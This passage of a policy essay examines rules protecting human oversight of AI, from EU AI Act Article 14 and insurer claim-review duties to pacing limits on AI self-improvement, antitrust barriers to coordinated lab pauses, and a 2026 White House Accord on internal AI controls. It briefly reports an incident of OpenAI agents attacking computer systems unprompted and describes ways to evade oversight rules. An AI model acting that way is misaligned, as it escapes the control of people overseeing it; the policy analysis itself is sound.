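Only 53% of players voted for the fine. Of those, 82% cooperated in the next round when their group's vote had brought it in, compared with 58% when the computer had imposed it. Because these players had all voted the same way, the gap did not come from more cooperative people choosing the fine. Players who had voted against it cooperated about equally often either way (41% and 42%), so losing the vote did not at first make them more or less willing to comply. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to the fine itself and 14 to the players having chosen it. Most of the rest came from differences between the people who voted for the fine and those who voted against it.

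The fine was also quite weak, which probably allowed the vote to have a larger effect. It turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but cooperating had the higher expected score only for a player who was about 94% sure that the partner would cooperate too. With a fine of 30 points instead of 12, 60% would have been enough.

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, checked the finding in two ways. They confirmed it by applying a different statistical method to the same data. They also ran a new experiment in which students added up numbers and their group either voted for payment by results or had it imposed on them. In this experiment, the vote made no difference to how much work the students did. Each student's pay depended only on their own sums, so nobody had to guess what the others would do, and the researchers suggest that voting may matter only when people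 have to guess.

If that is right, agreement matters least where enforcement is strong. An insurer that is certain to pay a penalty larger than the 0.7 million it gains by dropping its checkers will keep them, whoever wrote the law. If inspectors seldom come, it will keep its checkers only if it expects its rivals to keep theirs, and having voted for the rule together may lead it to expect that. But this evidence comes from a game that students played for about $25 each, so it is a weak guide to how insurers would behave.

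### When people punish the wrong person

Most early experiments of this kind took place in the United States and western Europe. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports one with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token a player put into a joint project earned 0.4 tokens for each member, so a player always earned more by keeping it. In half of the experiment, players could also spend a token to take three from another player anonymously.

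In Melbourne the chance to punish raised average contributions from 4.9 tokens to 14.1, and in Boston from 9.3 to 18. In Athens contributions were 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment helped in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no reliable difference in the other five. People everywhere punished free riders. In some cities they also punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had, and cooperation was lowest in the cities where they did this most. Revenge explains part of this, since people who had lost tokens in one round tended to punish generous players in the next. Some may also have resented being made to look less generous.

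This antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that private penalties work better alongside good courts and police, and don't simply replace them. They also saw this as a reason why modern states discourage revenge and punish offenders themselves.

If the ten insurers could all file complaints against and fine one another, rivals might be quick to find fault with an insurer that reviews every refusal, because it makes them look careless. Törbel avoided this by giving enforcement to one known official, whose employers could replace him. The 2018 experiment used a similar solution in the laboratory, with an elected judge.

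### A handful of frontier labs

Near the end of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom described the groups most likely to adopt good rules for themselves. These groups are small and stable. Their members agree that they will suffer if they do nothing, the new rule would affect most of them in similar ways, and they care about the long run. They can easily find out what the others are doing, and they already trust one another somewhat. Neither she nor Cox and colleagues were writing about AI companies, but her list can be applied to them.

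There are only a few frontier labs, which should make it easier for them to agree on enforcement but does not guarantee that they will. In *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, a handbook chapter, Ostrom counted the effect of group size as one of two major puzzles that theory had not solved. The other was the effect of differences between members, and the labs differ a good deal. A leading lab loses more by slowing down than a trailing one, which may see a pause as a chance to catch up.

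Boundaries are harder to enforce among AI labs. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, which keeps the group small for now. But while Törbel could refuse newcomers the right to graze, no lab has the authority to stop newcomers from training models. If the existing labs slowed down, newcomers could also catch up more easily. Only a government, or possibly the firms that supply the chips, could keep them out.

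In Törbel, villagers could see cheating, because anyone grazing an extra cow had to walk it up the path in front of them. AI labs can test a rival's model the day it is published, but they see little of what happens before release. They cannot see how many safety tests the developer skipped or how far it has handed its own research to AI, the things a limit would cover.

Whether repeated dealing encourages labs to keep their promises depends on what they expect. They have released competing models for years and expect to keep doing so, which gives each a reason to protect its reputation with the rest. But a lab that expects one decisive breakthrough, as in the Armstrong model, has little to fear from being expelled from an agreement afterwards. Promises between labs therefore become less reliable as the labs come to think such a breakthrough is near.

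Slow change is the condition that AI most clearly fails to meet. A cow eats about as much as it did in 1517, so the villagers could leave the rule alone for centuries and correct small mistakes as they noticed them. A limit on what AI models may do, or on how much computing power may go into one, could be out of date within a year. The labs would have to renegotiate it repeatedly, and each time a lab that stood to lose from the new version could walk away.

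Törbel's villagers ate the cheese from the alp, so they would have hurt themselves by ruining it. Most of the people at risk from the labs do not run a lab, a difference that Ostrom's list does not show. By her third principle, those people ought to have a part in changing the rules.

### Thousands of firms that use AI

There are too many firms adopting AI for them all to meet and agree on rules as a village can. The group also has no clear boundary, since almost any business can start using AI by buying a subscription. Some trades come much closer to meeting these conditions. Insurers, banks and hospitals need licences, so there is a list of members, and a regulator can remove a firm from it. Ten insurers in one country might be able to agree on limits to automation and enforce them, even though ten thousand assorted companies could not.

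The ten insurers would still find it hard to see how carefully their rivals check claims. Claimants notice bad decisions first, but they rarely know whether a person read their file. The finding about monitors is most useful here. Inspectors who answered only to the insurers would not be accountable to the claimants, who depend on careful checking. Inspectors whom claimants could complain about and help to replace would be closer to the Nepalese guards.

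Insurers meet the condition of repeated dealing better than the labs do, since those in one market tend to face each other for decades and none expects to win outright. But while a village could shame a family or shut it out of the alp, insurers have few ways to punish a cheat. An insurer's easiest response is to cut its own checkers too, which harms the careful firms and their customers along with the cheat. The insurers would need a penalty that falls only on the offender, but competitors who fine each other can easily end up fixing prices.

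Claims work changes slowly, and a claim for a burst pipe looks much as it did thirty years ago. The software changes faster, and a supplier may update it without the insurer choosing to. That favours rules about the person over rules about the machine. The rule "somebody with authority to overturn a refusal must read it" would survive several generations of software, much as the winter hay rule survived changes in the herd.

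Ostrom's eighth principle suggests how such trades might fit together. The law could set a minimum, such as a right to have a person review a refusal, and each trade could write and enforce its own detailed rules within it, since hospital staff, for example, know better than legislators which scans need a second reader. Cox and colleagues' cases give moderate support to this kind of nesting, and more support to letting people change the rules they live under. Markets may weaken such arrangements. In the same evidence, villages tended to lose control of a shared resource as outside buyers offered members other ways to earn, and an insurer's owners can always move their money to a trade that has no such rules.

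## What a rule protecting human oversight would require

A law could require the ten insurers to have someone with the authority to overturn refusals read each one. This rule would be easy to write, but an inspector cannot see whether anyone reads the refusals. The inspector can see that an insurer employs forty checkers, that their contracts let them overturn refusals, and that a checker's name appears beside every decision. All of this could be true even if the checkers approve a file every two seconds.

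A firm can show its checkers' authority in writing, but their knowledge and time leave fewer traces. Legislators, economists and AI companies have proposed four main kinds of rule, and a firm could obey each one in name only:

| Rule | What the firm must do | What an inspector can see | How to comply in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review duty | Have a person able to check and reverse the system's decisions | Training records, a log of approvals, a stop button | Approve files unread |
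| Minimum staffing | Keep a set number of people on the job | Payroll and rotas | Hire cheap staff, or give the checkers other work |
| Price on automation | Pay a charge for each task done by AI | Layoffs, AI bills | Have a person click "approve" and call the task human |
| Speed limit on AI research | Wait before using a new model to build better ones | Records of which model did which job | Call the work safety research |

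Review duties and staffing rules protect oversight directly. A price on automation only makes it less profitable to replace people, and a speed limit gives people time to examine a model before it helps build the next one.

### Article 14

The best-known review duty is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, mostly identified by their use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine among the areas covered. The Act's list also includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling claims, so the duty might not apply to the ten insurers.

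Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which is the company that develops a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults;
2. remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, a tendency known as automation bias;
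3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

An inspector can test the button by pressing it, and can ask to see decisions that overseers have reversed. Understanding, awareness and correct interpretation are harder to check because they are in the overseers' heads. The list also describes what people must be able to do, so an overseer who could reverse decisions but never does may still satisfy it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee, although overseers usually run out of time first when AI speeds up the work.

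Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule requires an actual check, not just the ability to make one, so an inspector can look for two signatures. But EU or national law may waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

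These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write down how firms can comply.

### Whether required reviewers review

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software picked them out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and Cigna had a doctor's signature on these refusals. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete.

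Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can do this well, but Green found evidence suggesting they cannot. He also thought the requirement could do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable when the government ought to fix or drop it. He wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. His warning has had limited effect, and Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

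Bastani and Cachon found that careful checking becomes harder to motivate as AI improves, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose that the effort of reading a file properly is equivalent to a loss of 10 for the checker, and that an insurer withholds the fee for a file only if a mistake later comes to light and shows that the checker skipped it. If the software makes a mistake in one file in ten, a checker who signs without reading loses the fee one time in ten, so a fee of 100 is just enough to make reading worthwhile. If the software makes a mistake in one file in a hundred, the fee has to be 1,000.

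Suppose each mistake costs the insurer 2,000. If one file in ten contains a mistake, reading a file saves 200 on average, so a fee of 100 is worth paying. If one in a hundred does, reading saves only 20. That is still more than the effort it takes, but the insurer would have to pay 1,000 to get the file read, so it will either accept unread approvals or dismiss the checkers.

Managers can do better by planting mistakes in the files. If one file in twenty contains a planted mistake and checkers earn a little over 200 for each one they catch, reading the files is worth their effort however good the software becomes. These payments cost the insurer about 10 per file on average.

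Some evidence is more encouraging. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports an experiment with 280 runs of AI-assisted social science and concludes that human oversight makes such research reliable. Three expert judges looked for critical defects in the approved work without knowing which set-up had produced it. In the supervised arm, a researcher could refuse to approve a flawed study, and the experimenters counted such a refusal as a success. That is a sensible way to score a check, but a researcher who found some flaw in everything would also score well.

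The supervisor in that experiment was there to catch flaws and had the expertise and the power to stop the work. Cigna's doctors presumably had the expertise and the power too, but according to ProPublica they had almost no time. A rule that only requires a qualified person to sign would be easy to enforce, but it would treat the two arrangements alike and may protect very little.

### Measuring control

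A rule requiring real human control needs something inspectors can measure. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches. One is a checklist that asks whether overseers have been trained and warned about over-reliance, and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but an insurer whose checkers never catch a mistake could pass. The other is to watch overseers at work and count how many faulty outputs they catch. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes money and expertise, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Somebody also has to decide whether to repeat the test whenever the software or staff changes.

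Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing people when its results are unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and small firms would not know whether they were breaking the law.

Testing may add little work in a trade that handles many similar files. Suppose an inspector wants to distinguish an insurer whose checkers catch 80% of mistakes from one whose checkers catch half. Ten planted mistakes are too few, because the worse insurer would still catch seven or more about one time in six. With 50, the inspector would rarely confuse the two. If the inspector hid the 50 mistakes among 950 real claims and each file took an hour, forty checkers would finish in about three days, and only 50 of the 1,000 hours would be extra work. The test would have to be unannounced, since people read more carefully when they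 know someone is watching.

Limiting the number of files each person reviews is simpler still. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of AI output stays above what reviewers can handle, and looks for ways to limit that load without judging the content. If a claim takes an hour to read, a law could allow each checker eight a day, and an inspector could verify compliance by dividing the day's claims by the number of checkers. The limit would not ensure that checkers read every claim, but it would remove the pressure that makes conscientious people skim.

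Such limits can also require too much checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure planted in them. In an exploratory analysis, looking up a single figure beat both the least and the most checking. The advantage was under a minute per draft when 2% of drafts had an error, and about four minutes when 5% did. If human reviewers are similar, the right amount of checking depends on the error rate, and a law that fixes an hour per file will be wrong for some kinds of claim from the start.

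### Two people in the cab

A staffing rule is easier to justify when the extra person has a job that nobody else can do. American freight trains had about five crew members in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, and some railroads have since moved to one. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) recounts that in July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. American regulators began studying crew sizes the next month, and in 2024 they issued a rule that trains must normally have at least two people on board.

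The rule allows exceptions to its two-person minimum. Smaller railroads can run one-person trains after notifying the regulator if they carry no hazardous materials or have already carried them with one-person crews for at least two years. The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, need approval. They must submit a detailed risk assessment, which the public has 60 days to comment on, and the regulator approves the plan only if it is "as safe or safer than" a two-person crew. Approved railroads then report safety data every year. First Coast Railroad applied to run one-person crews in 2026, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

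A similar law for insurers could set a default number of checkers and let an insurer employ fewer if it proved that its decisions would be at least as accurate. The insurer's annual reports would help show whether the default was too high.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. In 2019 the same regulator dropped an earlier crew proposal because its accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe. In 2024 it still lacked such data but required two people anyway, citing longer trains, a rise of more than 40% between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human factors, and tasks such as setting a hand brake that need a second person. The court accepted this reasoning because an agency does not need gold-standard statistics before it acts. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects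 that one-person crews have been running safely and that no substantial data supports the mandate.

The rule has been in force since June 2024, and the court upheld it on 11 August 2026 by two votes to one. Its future is uncertain. The Trump administration defended it in court, and the train drivers' union BLET thanked the administration for doing so. But the biggest railroads have asked the administration to repeal the rule, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*, and a Missouri congressman has introduced a bill to overturn it. The requirement has gone back and forth as the White House changed parties, according to *Missouri Congressman again seeks to overturn two-person crew rule*.

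Counting the people in a cab is easy, and even an inattentive conductor can set a hand brake. A claims checker contributes only judgement, so a checker who does not read the claims contributes nothing. Railroads also have to deal with inattention. Small railroads that use one-person crews under the notice procedure must fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm if the driver does nothing for a while and eventually stops the train. It detects activity, but a driver can touch the controls without looking at the track. Software that requires a claims checker to scroll to the end of a file would have the same weakness.

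### Charging for automation

A tax on automation avoids the question of how many checkers are enough, but the government has to know what to tax. That is easy in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where every automated task removes exactly one worker. Real tasks seldom divide so neatly between people and software. If a clerk approves 2,000 software decisions a day, the insurer can say that a person made all of them. Each of the ten insurers would owe 2.7 million a year for dropping its checkers, but could avoid the tax by employing one such clerk for 50,000 a year.

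Other taxes have problems too. A tax on AI use would also fall on software that helps checkers spot mistakes. A tax on layoffs would miss new insurers that never hired checkers, and would discourage established ones from hiring. A charge on each decision that nobody has properly reviewed would be better aimed at protecting oversight, but to collect it the government would need to know which reviews were real.

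### A waiting period for new models

At frontier labs, the decisions at risk are about how to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He does not think AI can yet build its own successor without people intervening in or understanding the process. But he thinks it may be able to soon, and that letting it do so would be dangerous.

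Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposal that would require a lab that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. People could use that time to study the new model.

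Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version that lasts 14 days, as an experiment it may extend. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and competitors. This is how a lab in a race would behave, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lab could lose its lead by waiting 90 days alone but probably not by waiting 14. A company might also leave such a gap if it saw little risk in recommending a law that may never pass.

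The effect of the rule depends heavily on the length of the wait. If a lab finishes a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait lets researchers use the newest one for 76 of those days, and a 60-day wait lets them use it for 30. With a 90-day wait, they are always one model behind. If new models arrive every 30 days, a 60-day wait keeps them two models behind, so the same rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up.

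Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, uses a detailed model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, it estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

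Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater" capabilities, so a lab could release its improvements in small steps, each below the threshold, and never have to wait. Under Anthropic's version, staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The exemption is sensible, since people should study a new model's dangers straight away, but much of this work overlaps with product development. A better method for making a model follow instructions, for example, helps with both.

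Only the lab's own records show which model did which job, so an inspector would need access to them and enough expertise to recognise capability research labelled as something else. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote shortly before Amodei's essay that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how to implement it, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version unless someone worked this out. A waiting period at least sets a specific number of days, and an outsider with access can check whether a lab respected it.

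### Outcomes and liability instead

Legislators could penalise bad results instead of regulating who checks decisions. A regulator could have independent experts re-examine a sample of each insurer's refused claims and fine any insurer that wrongly refused too many. Or the law could make insurers pay claimants more for each wrongful refusal. Either way, an insurer could choose the cheapest way to prevent mistakes, whether that is people, better software or a second AI system that reviews the first.

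This approach also adapts as AI improves. Suppose reading a file costs 10 and a wrongful refusal does 2,000 of harm. If the software errs once in a hundred files, reading each file prevents 20 of harm on average, so an insurer that had to pay for the harm would keep its checkers. If the software errs once in a thousand, reading prevents only 2, and a law requiring it would waste 8 per file, which policyholders would pay for in higher premiums.

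But liability works only if the injured party complains. If only one wronged claimant in ten complains, the insurer that errs once in a hundred files expects to pay 2 rather than 20 for each unread file, and will stop reading them. The law could make up for this with a penalty of ten times the harm, or regulators could look for mistakes themselves. The firm, not the checker, should bear the cost. *Flow-by-Flow* cites M. C. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they don't really control. A checker with 2,000 files a day is in that position.

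Amodei opposes relying on either regulation or liability alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks liability alone does not give companies the right incentives. This is clearest for the largest risks. A company cannot pay for a harm greater than everything it owns, and if people lose control of an AI system, a court may be unable to award damages. A regulator also cannot wait for enough disasters to calculate an error rate, so rules for frontier labs have to rely more on procedures such as waiting periods.

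For insurance claims, where mistakes are frequent and mostly correctable, limits on outcomes look better than a duty to review every claim. But they would not protect people's skill at checking claims, because an insurer might meet a strict limit on wrongful refusals with software alone. If the software later failed in a new way, the insurer would have nobody to notice. Legislators who worry about this could add a small staffing rule, such as requiring each insurer to have people decide one claim in twenty before they see the software's decision.

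## Agreements among competitors and the law against cartels

The ten insurers could act without waiting for a legislature by signing a contract in which each promises to keep its checkers and to pay the other nine a fine if it doesn't. In the United States that contract might be illegal, because competitors who agree to hold back can look like a cartel, a group of sellers who have agreed not to compete. The frontier labs faced the same legal problem in 2026, after several of their leaders said publicly that the industry should slow down.

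### From an open letter to a White House accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technology, asked every lab to stop training its largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the open letter, but no lab paused. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, blames the race itself, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Another reason, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the labs would not have known what to do with the extra time. He believes today's models are strong enough, but a lab that paused still could not be confident that the others would follow.

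By June 2026 Anthropic had made a conditional offer. Felstead describes an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The institute did not offer to stop alone, which it thought would only change which lab was in front. It wanted well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules about what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A lab that sincerely holds this position is in an assurance game.

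In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that did not commit any company to anything. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

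Amodei published his own essay on 12 September. He was worried about AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Anthropic committed to this regardless of what the others did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between labs was legally difficult and would need government support.

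Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis followed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed working through. In the replies Berkowitz quotes, nobody named a speed, date or limit. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks ignored what a lab would lose by slowing down alone, but his challenge is fair for steps a lab could take by itself with little loss.

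Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He spoke of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A firm in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to want regulation if it also binds its rivals.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products in a federal court in California, on behalf of all US subscribers. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions worth less.

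Eleven days later Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part. As quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the text calls for four layers of control inside each company:

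1. controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the faults they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same things;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

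The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Accord sets no limit on speed, so a company could double its pace of development and still keep every promise. It also includes no penalty, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying of the companies that "they're going to be policing each other". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei did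 too, and that Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. In Hardin's terms, the Accord is mutual and agreed upon, but not coercive.

Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that the minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors are supposed to check, were due a month later, by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor.

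Anthropic also went further on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other labs keep working in the meantime, and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research.

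### Why a pact to slow down looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. Others, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", and courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because rival labs would be promising one another not to build or sell new models.

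The law against cartels is strict because sellers who agree to sell less can charge more, and they can nearly always give a respectable reason for the agreement. Competitors can also agree to hold back technology for the same purpose. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

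A court would be suspicious of an agreement among labs to slow down, because they could profit from it at their customers' expense. Suppose four labs each spend 10 billion a year on better models, mostly to avoid losing customers to one another. If all four halve that spending, each saves 5 billion and keeps its customers, who get slower improvement for the same price. Labs with no interest in safety would gladly sign that agreement, so the labs' willingness to slow down together is not evidence that it makes anyone safer.

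Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the per se rule. In that case, the Supreme Court called price-fixing and output limits ordinarily illegal because they are so likely to harm competition. But the Court did not apply this automatic ban to the NCAA, because college football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. It considered the colleges' reasons before it struck down their limits on televised games. A lab could argue that advanced AI also needs some common rules before anyone can sell it safely, but it would still have to persuade the court that the pause did more good than harm to competition.

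*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes it difficult for competitors to defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another on price, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided, in passing the Act, that competition gives better results, and the Court refused to consider whether it was too dangerous for one profession. Eight years later the Court used the same words against dentists in Indiana who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatments were necessary.

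The ten insurers' defence would resemble the engineers'. They would have to argue that price competition makes insurers careless about refusals, and that claimants are better off if none of the ten can cut its checkers. They might at least avoid the per se rule, since a promise to keep checkers doesn't limit how many policies anyone sells. Felstead thinks the labs may have some defence too, because a disaster caused by AI would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But the engineers could have made the same argument, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer.

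A lab's lawyers must consider the cost of being sued as well as the chance of losing. Successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers show that a slowdown made each subscription worth 1 dollar a month less for a year. Their loss is 120 million dollars and the award is 360 million. The plaintiffs may collect all of it from any one defendant, even a lab that joined purely for safety, and federal antitrust law gives that defendant no right to make the others contribute. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to, so the law can discourage cooperation that a court might have allowed.

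### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the best-developed plan for a coordinated pause. Under their plan, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and find ways to contain it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

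The scheme comes in several versions, which differ in what makes the other labs stop. Felstead sets out the legal risk of each:

| Version | Why a lab stops when a rival's model fails | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides to, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It promised the other labs | High, and possibly illegal per se |
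| Mutual auditor | Its contract with a shared auditor requires it | In between |
| Legal requirement | The law requires it | Little or none |

Voluntary pausing is legally safe but weak in practice because no lab has promised anything. Each lab has to guess what the others will do. A formal agreement would remove the guesswork, but it would commit the labs in writing to supply less, which could violate cartel law.

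The shared auditor is an attempt to coordinate the labs without an agreement among them. Each lab signs only with the auditor, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work, and courts have found agreements among competitors in similar arrangements. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a chain of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors asking each to impose the same minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Every letter named all eight. There was no direct proof that the distributors had discussed the proposal among themselves, but the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because each knew that the others had received it and that the plan needed all of them to take part.

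Felstead calls the underlying difficulty a "quagmire". A pause works only if labs commit themselves to it, notify one another, check that the others have stopped and punish anyone who hasn't. A plaintiff needs the same facts to prove that a conspiracy exists and what its terms are. An agreement too vague to convict anyone would probably also be too vague to solve the labs' prisoner's dilemma.

### The subscribers' case

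The four subscribers accept that a lab may slow down on its own, or ask Congress or the White House for regulation or even for an exemption from antitrust law. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues on safety grounds that AI will spin out of control if profit-making companies manage its safety through private agreements.

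The subscribers' main evidence is the exchange of 12 September, and *Interstate Circuit* helps them. Amodei publicly proposed a plan that could work only if his rivals joined, and three of them endorsed it within nine hours. But the film distributors went on to write the minimum prices into their contracts, whereas the labs' leaders had agreed only on a direction. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. The subscribers will probably need evidence of private talks or later joint conduct. They must also show that their subscriptions improved more slowly than they otherwise would have.

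The argument that the coordination began with the July statement is weaker. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that hurt truckers, because competitors may petition the government jointly even for selfish reasons. The employees' statement was also a petition, though a judge could still admit it as evidence of the labs' purpose in their other actions.

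Even if the suit fails, it has made attending another meeting about pacing legally riskier. The companies' actions since then are consistent with caution. Anthropic described its November measures as voluntary and unilateral. In the Accord, the signatories declared that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and none promised the others to develop it more slowly. It is hard to know how much the law contributed to this, since a company that didn't want to slow down would have preferred the same wording.

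### A waiver or a law

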